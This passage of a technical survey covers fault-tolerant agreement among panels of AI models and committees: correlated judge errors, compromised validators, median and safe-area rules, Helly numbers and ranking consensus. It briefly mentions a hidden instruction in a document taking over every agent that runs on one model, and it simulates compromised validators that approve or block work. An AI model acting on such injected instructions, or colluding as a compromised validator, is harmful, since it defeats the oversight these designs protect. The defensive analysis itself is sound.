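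These percentages can make shared failure look more common than it is, because they leave out the questions on which only one model was wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes those questions by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. For example, suppose two models are both wrong on 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 18. They agree on 90% of their joint errors, but if at least one of them is wrong on 100 questions, the broader measure is 18%.

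The most detailed measurement for panels of judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

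effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for any panel whose errors all have the same positive correlation with one another.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas judges with the same error patterns but independent votes would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but with independent votes the expected number is fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting judges by accuracy or estimating their error rates closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

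The choice of test may partly explain this. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and a judge that departs from a narrow human majority isn't clearly wrong. But the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes, on a different task in which the judges compared two answers. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models have since appeared, so the figure may have changed. More accurate models may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

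Confidence may not reveal a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to be conclusive, since one comparison rests on only 12 shared errors.

In Kohli's main test, the best single judge did about as well as the panel. In the study of Colombian law, the best single model scored 90.5%, against 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models. If accuracy were the only aim, a company might do better to use its best model alone. But a group also has to protect against an attacker, and the best model gives no protection if the attacker controls it.

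### A simulation with compromised validators

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) simulated the two ways an attacker might use such control. Five validators, of which zero to five are compromised, check a piece of software work. An honest validator judges it correctly with probability 0.7. Each validator can pass the work, give a warning or block it, and one block stops the work under every voting rule.

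When the compromised validators always pass the work, stricter approval rules tolerate more of them. If all five validators must approve, bad work gets through less than 1% of the time with two compromised, 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. A majority rule lets through 2.2% of bad work with only two compromised.

A single compromised validator that always blocks stops all good work under every rule. A veto effectively sets the quorum at n, which violates q ≤ n − t − u once t is 1. Prifti and colleagues accept this because each block goes to a human and the log shows which validator was responsible. That works if someone is available to review the block and it is safe to wait.

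The figures for bad approvals depend on honest validators making mistakes independently. With four validators compromised, the one honest validator passes bad work 14.8% of the time. With three compromised, both honest validators must make that mistake, and 14.8% of 14.8% is the reported 2.2%. If the two missed the same problems, the rate would stay near 14.8%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Prifti and colleagues do allow for shared blind spots. Suppose each of K validators misses a fault with probability p, and in a share ρ of cases they all miss it or catch it together. The probability that all K miss it is then

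ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ.

With p = 0.2, three independent validators miss 0.8% of faults. If ρ is 0.3, they miss about 6.6%, and five validators still miss about 6.0%. Adding more validators cannot bring the rate below ρp, which is 6% here.

### Counting participants that share a base model

Seven agents that run on one model should not count as seven independent participants. A cautious rule is to set e to at least the number of participants that run on the most common model in the group, unless tests support a smaller figure. The same applies to u, because a provider's outage can stop every copy from responding at once.

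Suppose ten participants run on five models, two on each, and t is 1. Then e and u are both 2, and the quorum can be 6 or 7. If two of the models share an error, e rises to 4 and the same quorums still work, but if three do, no quorum works. If the ten are instead divided four, three and three among three models, e and u are both 4. This e is acceptable, but u is too high. The quorum must be at least 6 to prevent conflicting decisions, and only five endorsements are guaranteed for a good proposal while the largest provider is down.

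If an attack on one copy of a model would work on all of them, every copy counts toward t. For example, a hidden instruction in a document may take control of every agent that runs on the same model. Ten participants without signatures can tolerate at most three faults, so at most three of them should share a model. Copies reduce random errors but offer little protection against an error built into the model.

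Participants on different models can still depend on the same evidence. He and Yu warn that one corrupted source can matter more than variety among the models. If all ten participants rely on the same false test report, nine honest ones may endorse the same wrong proposal. Human committees also count among the participants that may fail if they read that report or all use the same AI assistant to summarise it.

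Designers often recommend using models from different vendors, as deVadoss and Artzt do. The results of Nogueira and colleagues indicate that this helps, but vendor names are a poor guide to how much. Kohli's judges came from seven model families and still counted for only about two independent votes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the models' accuracy and shared characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often they agreed on errors, so a list of vendors would miss much of the dependence.

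He and Yu therefore count diversity only when it measurably lowers e or u. They give an example with invented figures for seven participants and t = 1. With seven copies of one model, e = 5 and u = 2, and no quorum works. With seven participants from three model families, e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of 5 works. The example shows how much diversity could matter, but it isn't evidence that using three families would lower e and u to those values.

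To measure e, the designer has to give participants proposals known to be wrong and record how many endorse each one. The average correlation between pairs isn't enough. For example, suppose two groups of ten honest participants each judge many wrong proposals. In the first group, a random four participants endorse the proposal in 15% of cases, and nobody endorses it in the rest. In the second, all ten endorse it in 2% of cases, a random one does in 40%, and nobody does in the rest. In both groups, each participant is wrong 6% of the time and the correlation between any two is about 0.29, so both have about 2.8 effective votes. But with a quorum of 6, the first group never approves a wrong proposal, while the second does so 2% of the time.

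Rare joint failures take many tests to detect. If 500 tests produce no wrong approvals, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrong approvals is below about 0.6%. The researchers He and Yu suggest that the estimates should expire after about 30 days, and immediately if a model, tool or search source changes. Even current estimates apply only to the kinds of case tested, and an attacker who knows which kinds those were can submit a different one.

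## Deciding on a number or a point

Once the designer has chosen t, the participants need a rule that turns their proposals into one decision. For a single number, they sort the proposals, drop the t lowest and the t highest, and choose from the rest. We assume for now that all honest participants have the same list of proposals.

### Trimming a list of numbers

For 0, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 40 with t = 2, the rule drops the two lowest proposals (0 and 4) and the two highest (8 and 40), leaving 5, 6 and 6. The company can then take their mean (about 5.7 hours), the midpoint between the lowest and the highest (5.5) or the median (6). All of these lie in the honest range, whichever participants are faulty. At most two participants are faulty, so at least one of the three lowest proposals came from an honest participant, who proposed 5 or less. By the same argument, at least one honest participant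 proposed 6 or more. Everything from 5 to 6, the safe area of this list, therefore lies between two honest proposals. In general, the safe area runs from the (t + 1)-th lowest proposal to the (t + 1)-th highest, and it always exists if n is greater than 2t.

Trimming does not identify the faulty participants, and in the example it discards two honest proposals, 4 and 8. Dropping the two proposals that look most unusual instead would not guarantee a result within the honest range. Suppose the honest proposals are 2, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and both faulty participants propose 8. The median is 6, and the two proposals furthest from it are the honest 2 and one of the 8s. The remaining five have a mean of 6.2, which is above every honest proposal.

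A participant that stays silent in a punctual network must be faulty, so the group can trim fewer proposals. Dufay and colleagues drop k − (n − t) proposals from each end, where k is the number received. If the participant that said 0 had sent nothing, the group would have six proposals and drop only one from each end, leaving a safe interval from 5 to 8.

How the system chooses among the remaining numbers matters most if the designer has set t too low. Suppose t is 2, but three of the seven participants are faulty and all say 40 hours, while the honest ones say 4, 5, 6 and 6. Dropping two numbers from each end leaves 6, 6 and 40, whose mean is 17.3 hours and whose median is 6. The median stays in the honest range as long as most proposals on the common list are honest, so taking the median doesn't depend on t. But producing that list still depends on t, and without signatures, three faulty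 participants out of seven could prevent it.

### What the median adds when participants have interests

An honest participant reports its own judgement, but a committee that cares about the outcome may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the company uses the mean of the trimmed list, and one committee thinks 5 hours is right. If it says 5, the result is about 5.7. If it says 0 instead, the list becomes 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 8, 40. Trimming leaves 4, 6 and 6, and the result falls to about 5.3, which is closer to what the committee wants. Under the strict definition the committee is now faulty, although nobody has attacked it. When a rule rewards exaggeration, participants with ordinary motives can therefore use up the limit of t faulty participants.

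Using the median removes this temptation. The median is 6, and the committee that wants 5 cannot lower it. Any proposal of 6 or less leaves the median unchanged, and a higher proposal can only move it further from 5. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a participant that wants 8. A participant whose figure is the median already has what it wants.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody gains by misreporting. The argument assumes *single-peaked* preferences, where each participant has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Preferences about the maintenance hour can break this assumption, because someone who wants 03:00 may prefer 23:00 to noon.

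In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that if a rule uses only participants' favourite values, treats all participants alike and is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences, it must be a median of the proposals and some fixed values that the designer adds beforehand. The designer can choose these fixed values to favour lower or higher results. With seven proposals, adding four zeros and two very large numbers makes the median of all thirteen values equal to the third-lowest proposal, which is 5 hours in the example. This suits a company that fears long runs, and the result stays in the honest range because the third-lowest proposal is the lower end of the safe interval.

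However, some strategy-proof rules don't satisfy convex validity. If the designer adds six fixed values of 2 hours, the median of the thirteen numbers is 2, which is below every honest proposal. No participant can gain by lying, but the designer has largely made the decision in advance.

Blockchain oracles combine several price reports into one figure that other programs act on. Both properties matter for them because a reporter may be hostile or may profit from a higher price.

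### Why coordinate-by-coordinate medians fail

Many proposals consist of several numbers, such as a budget divided among risks or a set of limits for an agent. Each proposal is a point with d coordinates. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a point far from anything the participants want.

Suppose three honest participants must divide a testing budget among three risks, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their proposals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median in each coordinate is 0, so the combined decision is (0, 0, 0), which allocates nothing.

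Scaling the medians up to the full budget is impossible when they are all zero, and it can distort other results. Suppose three proposals divide 100 hours among four risks as (50, 0, 0, 50), (0, 50, 0, 50) and (0, 0, 50, 50). The coordinate medians are (0, 0, 0, 50). Scaled up to 100 hours, they become (0, 0, 0, 100), which gives the fourth risk twice what anyone proposed and the other three nothing.

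The problem also arises outside budgets. Suppose seven participants set a time limit and a spending limit for an agent. Three honest participants propose 2 hours and $1,000, and two propose 10 hours and $100, because all five think a long run is acceptable only with a low spending limit. If both faulty participants propose 10 hours and $1,000, the median limits are 10 hours and $1,000. Each median is within the range of honest proposals for that limit, but every honest participant wanted to avoid this combination.

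### The safe area and the Helly number

The remedy is to choose from the safe area of whole proposals, with weighted averages as the range. Every decision in it uses the full budget if the honest proposals do. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, write the safe area as follows, with Y for the list of proposals and H(T) for the range of a sublist T:

Γ(Y) = the intersection of H(T) over all T that leave out exactly t proposals.

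One of the sublists contains only honest proposals, so every point in the safe area also lies in the honest range.

In several dimensions, the safe area can be empty. This happens, for example, when three participants propose the corners A, B and C of a triangle and t = 1. Because the participant at A may be faulty, the decision must lie on side BC. For the same reason, it must also lie on AC and AB, but no point lies on all three sides. The three participants who each wanted the whole budget for a different risk are in this position. Their proposals are the corners of a triangle in the plane where the three shares add up to 1.

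Adding a fourth participant always solves the problem for t = 1 in a plane. If the four proposals form a square, the point where the diagonals cross is safe, because removing any one corner leaves a triangle that still contains it. If one proposal lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that proposal is safe, because removing it leaves the triangle around it, and removing any other proposal leaves it in the list.

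The *Helly number*, ω, extends this count to other kinds of proposal. It is the smallest number h such that, in any finite collection of ranges, if every h of them have a point in common, then all of them do. On a line, ω is 2, because intervals that overlap in pairs all share a point. In a plane, ω is 3. It must be more than 2 because the sides of the triangle meet in pairs but have no common point. For points with d coordinates and straight-line ranges, ω = d + 1.

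A group whose members hold a common list can always find a safe decision if n is greater than ωt. Nowak and Rybicki (2019) prove this in *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* by counting participants. Each of the ranges that define the safe area leaves out t participants, so any ω of them together leave out at most ωt. Since n is larger than that, at least one participant is included in all ω ranges, and its proposal lies in each of them. Any ω ranges therefore have a point in common, which by the definition of ω means that all the ranges do.

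They also prove that fewer participants are not enough for a large class of spaces in which ranges behave like ordinary convex shapes. If n is at most ωt, the participants can be divided into ω groups of at most t. Suppose each group makes a different proposal from a set of ω proposals whose range contains no other options, and that no proposal in the set lies in the range of the rest. If everyone is honest, they must decide on one of these proposals. But the group that made it could have been faulty and behaved the same way. The others couldn't tell the difference, so they would make the same decision, which would then be outside the range of the honest proposals.

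Vaidya and Garg prove the matching result for points with real-valued coordinates. In a punctual network without signatures, a group needs at least (d + 1)t + 1 or 3t + 1 participants, whichever is larger. Only coordinates that can vary independently count toward d. A budget divided among three risks has d = 2, because two shares determine the third. The table below gives the smallest group that can tolerate two faults in a punctual network.

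| Proposal | ω | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Several limits, each judged separately | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Budget divided among three risks | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Budget divided among five risks | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Point with ten independent coordinates | 11 | 23 | 23 |

A text represented by 1,000 independent coordinates would require 2,003 participants.

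### The standard protocol and its cost

So far, the participants have all had the same list. The standard protocol for a punctual network produces that list and then applies one rule to it.

1. Each participant sends its proposal by *Byzantine broadcast*, which makes all honest participants record the same value for that sender. If they agree only that the sender is faulty, they enter a default value.
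2. When all n broadcasts have finished, the honest participants have reached interactive consistency and hold the same list.
3. Each participant computes the safe area of the list and picks a point from it by a fixed rule. No further messages are needed.

Participants need the fixed rule to reach agreement. If the safe area is a whole region and one participant takes its centre while another takes a corner, both decisions are valid but they differ. Dufay and colleagues choose the point with the shortest binary encoding and break ties in a fixed way. Participants should also use exact arithmetic or the same software, since two programs that round differently may return different points.

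Vaidya and Garg find a safe point by linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear conditions at once. The program finds a single point that is a weighted average of the proposals in each sublist that leaves out t proposals. With seven participants, two faults and points in a plane, there are 21 such sublists. The resulting program has 107 variables and 168 constraints, and an ordinary computer solves it immediately. With 31 participants and ten faults, there are more than 44 million sublists. The method is therefore practical for a handful of committees but not for a large group with many possible faults.

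The protocol also requires a lot of communication. If a proposal takes L bits, the protocol sends on the order of Ln² bits, because participants must pass every proposal, including those from faulty senders, on to everyone. For ordinary agreement, researchers had already reduced this to roughly Ln bits for long messages. Doing the same for convex agreement is harder, because methods that compress the proposals lose information about their range. One earlier protocol solved the problem for whole numbers, but not for points.

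The 2026 protocol by Dufay and colleagues reduces the number of participants that must agree instead of compressing the proposals. It groups the participants into small, overlapping teams, each of which agrees on one value in the honest range and then acts as a single participant. Committees of teams combine these values by the safe-area rule and pass the results to a smaller number of larger teams. This repeats until only a few teams remain, and they send the final value to everyone. A fixed assignment method keeps the share of bad teams low, even against an attacker who chooses which participants to corrupt while the protocol runs.

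For n participants with long L-bit proposals from a finite set, total communication falls to about Ln log n bits. For points with real-valued coordinates, it grows only slightly faster than Ln. Both growth rates ignore constant factors. If the constants were equal, 100 participants with one-megabyte proposals would send about 0.7 gigabytes instead of 10. With seven participants and a few numbers each, the saving is too small to matter and the standard protocol is simpler.

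The new protocol also tolerates slightly fewer faults. For any fixed positive ε, it requires t to be below n/(ω + ε) if everyone knows beforehand how long an honest proposal can be, and below n/(ω + 1 + ε) otherwise. With 100 participants dividing a budget among three risks and ε = 0.1, the maximum is 32 faults if that length is known and 24 if it isn't, compared with 33 for the standard protocol. The maximum length matters because a faulty participant can submit a number with an enormous number of digits. The safe area may then be a single point with just as many digits, which honest participants would have to send to one another. A company can avoid this by fixing the format in advance, for instance two decimal places and a maximum value.

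### When close decisions are enough

Exact agreement requires random choices when messages can be arbitrarily late. *Approximate agreement* does not need them because it lets honest participants finish with slightly different values, as long as these lie within the range of honest proposals and within a chosen distance of one another.

The method repeats trimming over several rounds. Suppose A, B and C are honest and propose 4, 6 and 8 hours, while D is faulty and in each round sends 0 to A, 6 to B and 40 to C. Each honest participant sorts the four numbers, drops the lowest and the highest, and moves to the midpoint of the other two. In the first round, A sees 0, 4, 6 and 8 and moves to 5, B stays at 6, and C sees 4, 6, 8 and 40 and moves to 7. The gap between the highest and lowest honest numbers shrinks from 4 hours to 2. It is 1 hour after the second round and less than four minutes after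 the sixth.

This example assumes that every message arrives on time. When messages are late, a participant can wait for only n − t values, and two participants may hear from different groups. According to Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication*, an established protocol still works when n is greater than 3t, but in every round each participant must distribute its value by a form of broadcast that takes on the order of n² messages, for a total of about n³ per round. Their own protocols avoid that broadcast, so communication grows with n² instead.

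Agreeing on a point takes more participants when messages can arrive late than when they arrive on time. Each participant can count on receiving only n − t proposals, and t of those may still be faulty, so n − t must exceed ωt. With d coordinates, ω is d + 1, so the group needs at least (d + 2)t + 1 participants. Dividing a fixed budget among three risks involves two coordinates, because the third share follows from the other two. With two possible faults, this takes nine participants instead of seven.

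Approximate agreement is enough when each participant acts on its own value and small differences do no harm. Clock synchronisation is the classic case, since clocks that differ by a few microseconds are still useful. Approximate agreement would also be enough for several AI agents that each keep their own time limit. It isn't enough when the value determines a yes-or-no decision. If one participant has a limit of 5.98 hours and another has 6.02, they disagree on whether to permit a six-hour job, and they may still disagree after moving their values closer together.

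Groups that need one exact value even when messages are late can use the randomised protocol that Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues give in *Convex Consensus with Asynchronous Fallback*. It reaches exact convex agreement whether messages arrive on time or late, and tolerates more faults when they arrive on time. They prove that no protocol can improve on these limits.

### Labels on a graph

Options can lie between other options even when they are not numbers. Suppose seven participants must label a security incident, and the labels form a tree. "Incident" divides into "data leak" and "theft", "data leak" divides into "customer data" and "training data", and "theft" includes "stolen model". The range of a set of labels is those labels plus every label on the paths between them.

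Suppose three honest participants choose "customer data", two choose "training data", and both faulty participants choose "stolen model". With t = 2, a label is safe if it stays in the range after any two participants are removed. "Customer data" is safe because three participants chose it. "Data leak" is also safe, although nobody proposed it, because it still lies on a path between the remaining labels after any two removals. "Incident" isn't safe, because no path passes through it when the two faulty participants are removed. The group can therefore report a data leak and leave the exact kind open.

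The Helly number of a tree is 2, so seven participants can tolerate two faults however many labels there are. This is much better than treating the labels as unrelated names, because ω is m for m options with nothing in between, and the condition n > ωt then becomes n > mt, the requirement for honest-input validity. As with numbers, though, the option in between must be a real compromise, so "data leak" must be an acceptable description of both kinds of leak.

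On more general graphs, Nowak and Rybicki count a label as lying between two others if it is on a path with no shortcuts between them. The Helly number is the size of the largest set of labels that are all neighbours of one another, written ω. They also let participants finish on neighbouring labels when messages are late. On a tree this needs only n greater than 3t, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the longest distance between labels. Their method covers *chordal* graphs, in which every cycle of four or more labels has a shortcut, if n is greater than (ω + 1)t. It fails on a simple cycle of four labels because each label lies between two others, which leaves no outer label for the procedure to trim. In *Towards Round-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees*, Fuchs, Ghinea and Parsaeian (2025) note that even for punctual networks, the smallest possible number of rounds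 is well understood for real numbers but still open for other kinds of proposal.

### Agreeing on a whole region

A group may not want to reduce its proposals to one point immediately. Tseng and Vaidya (2013), in *Byzantine Convex Consensus*, let participants agree on a region inside the range of honest proposals. For the time limit, the result might be "anything from 5 to 6 hours" instead of 5.7 hours. The company could then choose the cheapest limit in that interval, or one that fits its working day, and still stay within the honest range.

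Their procedure works in a network where messages can arrive late, so the participants' regions are only approximately equal. Each participant first computes the safe area of the proposals it has received. In later rounds, the participants exchange regions and average them. The average of the intervals from 5 to 6 and from 4 to 6, for example, runs from 4.5 to 6. The distance between two regions is the furthest that any point of either lies from the other, which is 1 hour for these two intervals. Participants also check one another's calculations, so a faulty participant can submit a bad initial proposal but cannot get a wrongly computed region accepted. The group must have at least (d + 2)t + 1 members, the same number as for approximate agreement on a point.

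A region is useful when someone will apply another criterion later, but it is best if one party makes that choice. If each participant optimises over its own region, small differences between the regions can lead to very different results. Suppose limits of 5 and 6 hours cost almost the same and anything in between costs more. One participant may then choose 5 and another 6, although their regions are nearly identical.

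### Relaxing the condition in high dimensions

The required number of participants grows with every coordinate, so one might accept a slightly weaker guarantee to reduce it. In *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, Xiang and Vaidya (2016) tested several weaker guarantees and called their results "somewhat disappointing".

One relaxation accepts a decision if, for every choice of k coordinates, it lies in the range of the honest proposals restricted to those coordinates. With k = 1, each coordinate has to lie in its own honest range, and 3t + 1 participants are enough however many coordinates there are. This is the condition that allowed a budget of (0, 0, 0). Checking pairs of coordinates (k = 2) would rule out some bad combinations, but it requires (d + 1)t + 1 participants, as many as checking all d coordinates together.

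Another relaxation lets the decision lie up to a fixed distance δ outside the honest range. This doesn't reduce the number of participants needed either, for any finite δ, because the proposals can be so far apart that δ is negligible by comparison.

The group can be slightly smaller if the permitted distance from the honest range depends on how far apart the honest proposals are. Xiang and Vaidya show that for t = 1 and d ≥ 3 coordinates, d + 1 participants are enough, instead of d + 2, if the decision may fall outside the honest range by up to 1/(d − 1) of the largest distance between two honest proposals. With ten coordinates, the group needs 11 members instead of 12, and if the honest proposals are at most 9 units apart, the decision lies within 1 unit of their range. This error may be acceptable when honest participants nearly agree. For larger t, the paper has only partial results.

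A designer can usually make a larger reduction in the number of participants needed by separating the parts of a proposal that don't depend on one another. Dufay and colleagues prove that a group can run several convex agreements together, and that the part with the largest Helly number determines how many faults the group can tolerate. Suppose a proposal contains a budget divided among three risks and ten separate limits. Treated as one point with twelve independent coordinates, it has a Helly number of 13 and needs 27 participants to tolerate two faults. With the budget as one part and each limit as another, the largest Helly number is 3, and seven participants are enough. Separating the parts is sound only if every combination of acceptable parts is acceptable. The time and spending limits that honest participants wanted to trade off against each other therefore have to stay together as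 one point in a plane. A plane also has a Helly number of 3, so keeping them together requires no extra participants here.

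## Deciding on a ranking or on linked judgements

In some proposals, the parts constrain one another. A ranking answers one question for every pair of options, but a participant that puts option 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 must also put 1 above 3. A committee that accepts two premises must also accept what follows from them. If a group settles each question separately, its answers may contradict one another even if every participant is consistent.

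### Pareto validity and Arrow's theorem

*Pareto validity* requires the joint ranking to put one option above another whenever every honest participant does. If honest participants disagree about a pair, either order is allowed. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) obtained this condition by applying strong unanimity to each pair of options.

Suppose seven participants, two of them faulty, rank three security risks by urgency. Two honest participants submit 123, meaning that risk 1 comes first, and three submit 312. All five honest participants therefore put 1 above 2. The faulty participants submit 231. In a majority vote on each pair, 1 beats 2 by five to two, 2 beats 3 by four to three, and 3 beats 1 by five to two. These results form a *Condorcet cycle*, so no ranking can agree with all three.

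Sorting the risks by majority comparisons produces a ranking, but it may be a bad one. If a program starts by comparing risks 1 and 2 with risk 3, it puts 2 above 3 and 1 below 3. The resulting ranking, 231, is the one the faulty participants submitted, and it puts 2 above 1 even though every honest participant ranked 1 above 2. Melnyk and colleagues reject sorting for this reason.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that cycles are part of a wider problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a joint ranking. If such a rule puts one option above another whenever every participant does, and the joint order of two options depends only on how the participants order those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*), then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant's strict preferences always prevail.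 That participant may be faulty, so a dictatorship can't guarantee Pareto validity, and the group has to give up independence instead.

*Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) gives an example in which 40% of participants submit the ranking abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. Majorities of 65% put a above b, 75% put b above c, and 60% put c above a. Nehring and Pivato suggest overruling the smallest majority, which gives abc. But if b had not been on the list, c would have beaten a by 60% to 40%, so whoever decides whether to include b also decides the order of a and c.

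### An algorithm for agreeing on a ranking

Melnyk and colleagues adapted an existing procedure for agreeing on a single value. It needs a network that delivers messages on time but no signatures, and it runs for t + 1 rounds of five steps each. Each round has a different "dictator", a participant named in advance who holds power only for that round.

1. Each participant sends its current ranking to all the others.
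2. If a participant sees one option above another in at least n − t rankings, it sends everyone a message proposing that order.
3. If a participant receives the same proposed order from at least t + 1 participants, it fixes that order and rearranges its own ranking to fit.
4. The dictator sends its ranking to everyone.
5. Each participant adopts the dictator's ranking if it respects every order the participant has fixed. Otherwise the participant keeps its own.

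The threshold in step 2 is n − t because an order that all honest participants share has at least that many supporters. In step 3, t + 1 proposals must include at least one from an honest participant. With t + 1 rounds, at least one dictator is honest, and the honest participants are supposed to end that round with the same ranking. From then on, every comparison in that ranking has at least n − t supporters, so a later faulty dictator can't change it.

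With the seven rankings of security risks, an order needs five supporters in step 2. Both 1 above 2 and 3 above 1 have five, but 2 above 3 has only four. The honest participants fix the first two orders, which leaves 312 as the only possible ranking. If a faulty dictator then sends 231, these participants ignore it.

The paper claims that this works for any number of options as long as n is greater than 3t. If so, the tolerable share of faulty participants does not fall as the list of options grows.

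### Why n > 3t is not enough for four options

The claim fails with four participants, one of them faulty, who submit 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. All but the one that submitted 2341 put 1 above 2. If that participant is the faulty one, all honest participants put 1 above 2, so the joint ranking must too. By the same reasoning, 2 must be above 3 if 3412 came from the faulty participant, 3 above 4 if 4123 did, and 4 above 1 if 1234 did. The group can't tell which participant is faulty, so the joint ranking has to meet all four requirements, which is impossible because they form a cycle.

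Better communication would not prevent this conflict, which arises even if a trusted collector receives all four rankings and shows everyone the same list. Honest participants fix all four rankings in step 3 of the algorithm and can't rearrange them afterwards to avoid the conflict.

The paper's proof fails to cover this case because its lemma excludes only cycles of three options. Excluding those would be enough if the group had an order for every pair, since any longer cycle would then contain a cycle of three. Here, if 3 were above 1, then 1, 2 and 3 would form a cycle, and if 1 were above 3, then 1, 3 and 4 would. But the participants are split two against two on 1 and 3, so neither order reaches the threshold and there is no cycle of three.

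There seems to be no published correction of the paper, but the general count can be checked by hand. If there are m ≥ 3 options and n ≤ mt participants, the participants can be divided into m groups of at most t, with each group submitting a different rotation of the list 1, 2, …, m. Only one group opposes putting 1 above 2, only one opposes putting 2 above 3, and so on round to m above 1. Any of these groups could consist entirely of faulty participants, so the final ranking would have to keep all of these orders, which is impossible because they form a cycle. A consistent ranking therefore requires n > mt.

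This number is also sufficient if everyone has the same list of rankings. Suppose the pairwise orders with at least n − t supporters formed a cycle. The cycle would contain at most m orders, each with at most t opponents. Since n > mt, some participant would support all of them, by the same count as for safe areas. That is impossible because no participant's own ranking has a cycle. The condition n > mt is the condition n > ωt with ω = m.

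Ranking m options therefore requires as many participants as honest-input validity does with m possible values. Seven participants can tolerate two faults when they rank three options, but only one when they rank four, five or six. Five participants who submit the five rotations of 12345 provide a counterexample, for t = 1, to the claim by Melnyk and colleagues that their algorithm is easily seen to be correct when n is greater than 4t. If messages can be late, each tolerated fault requires one more participant, as it does for points, so ranking four options with one fault requires six participants.

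The same four-option cycle appears in work on blockchains, where computers try to process transactions in the order they arrived. *FairDAG* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with four computers, one of them possibly faulty, to show that no rule can always preserve an arrival order that all honest computers saw. The general test by Constantinescu and colleagues gives the same result, because no joint ranking is valid for all four possible sets of honest rankings.

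The algorithm as printed can fail even with three options, although n > 3t is the right bound for that case. The lemma assumes that each faulty participant sends everyone the same ranking. Suppose A, B and C are honest and submit 123, 231 and 312, and faulty D sends each of them a copy of its own ranking. A sees three rankings with 1 above 2 and three with 2 above 3. B sees three with 2 above 3 and three with 3 above 1, and C sees three with 3 above 1 and three with 1 above 2. Each of these orders gets two proposals, which is enough to fix it, so all three honest participants fix orders that form a cycle. They can avoid this by first using Byzantine broadcast to obtain a common list of rankings, as in the standard protocol for numbers.

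A larger group isn't always necessary if the honest participants are all estimating the same thing. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) assumes that honest comparisons are noisy evidence about one true set of scores. A group can then estimate those scores if it has enough comparisons and most participants are honest. The paper proves that no algorithm can do so reliably once half are faulty. This approach could suit several models that estimate which risks are most likely, if their errors are independent, but not committees that rank risks differently because they value different things.

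### Allowing ties

A group that is too small for Pareto validity can weaken the requirement by allowing ties. Kang and colleagues require only that an item comes *no later* than another if enough honest participants put it before the other. Items in a cycle go into one batch with no set order. Their protocol needs n > 3t to protect orders on which all honest participants agree, however many items there are, and n > 7t to protect orders on which only two thirds of them agree.

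In the four-option example, all four options end up tied, so the group has agreed but has not ranked anything. Blockchains need a strict ranking because they must process transactions one at a time. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to break ties with a fixed rule such as alphabetical order of the transactions' identifiers. The resulting ranking necessarily violates at least one order in the cycle.

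An outsider can also create ties on purpose. *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering* (Vafadar and Khabbazian, 2023) shows that someone who submits as few as two legitimate transactions can trap other people's transactions in a cycle, even when every computer is honest. The same can happen when participants rank options. Suppose three honest participants all put 1 above 2, and an outsider adds options 3 and 4. The participants now submit 1234, 4123 and 3412. Majorities put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 4 and 4 above 1. If the group treats options in a majority cycle as tied, the tie-break may put 2 above 1 although everybody prefers 1. An attacker would have to predict how honest participants will disagree about the new options, which is harder than timing a transaction. Still, a company should decide who may add options before it asks for rankings.

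### The Kemeny median

Pareto validity leaves many rankings open when honest participants disagree. The *Kemeny median* narrows the choice to the ranking with the smallest total distance to all those submitted, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently. For the seven rankings of security risks, the median is 312, with a total distance of 8. The rankings 123 and 231 each have a total distance of 10.

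Faulty participants can pull the median away from what the honest ones would have chosen. Melnyk and colleagues measure the damage by the joint ranking's total distance to the honest rankings, compared with the smallest total that any ranking could achieve. With k = n/t, they show that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a ratio below

k/(k − 2) = n/(n − 2t).

In a group of ten participants ranking two options, two participants are faulty. Five honest participants submit the ranking 12, while the other three honest participants and both faulty ones submit 21. The group sees five submissions of each ranking, and would see the same if the faulty participants were among those who submitted 12. If the group picks 21, five honest participants disagree with the result, compared with three if it picks 12. The ratio is 5/3, as the formula gives for k = 5.

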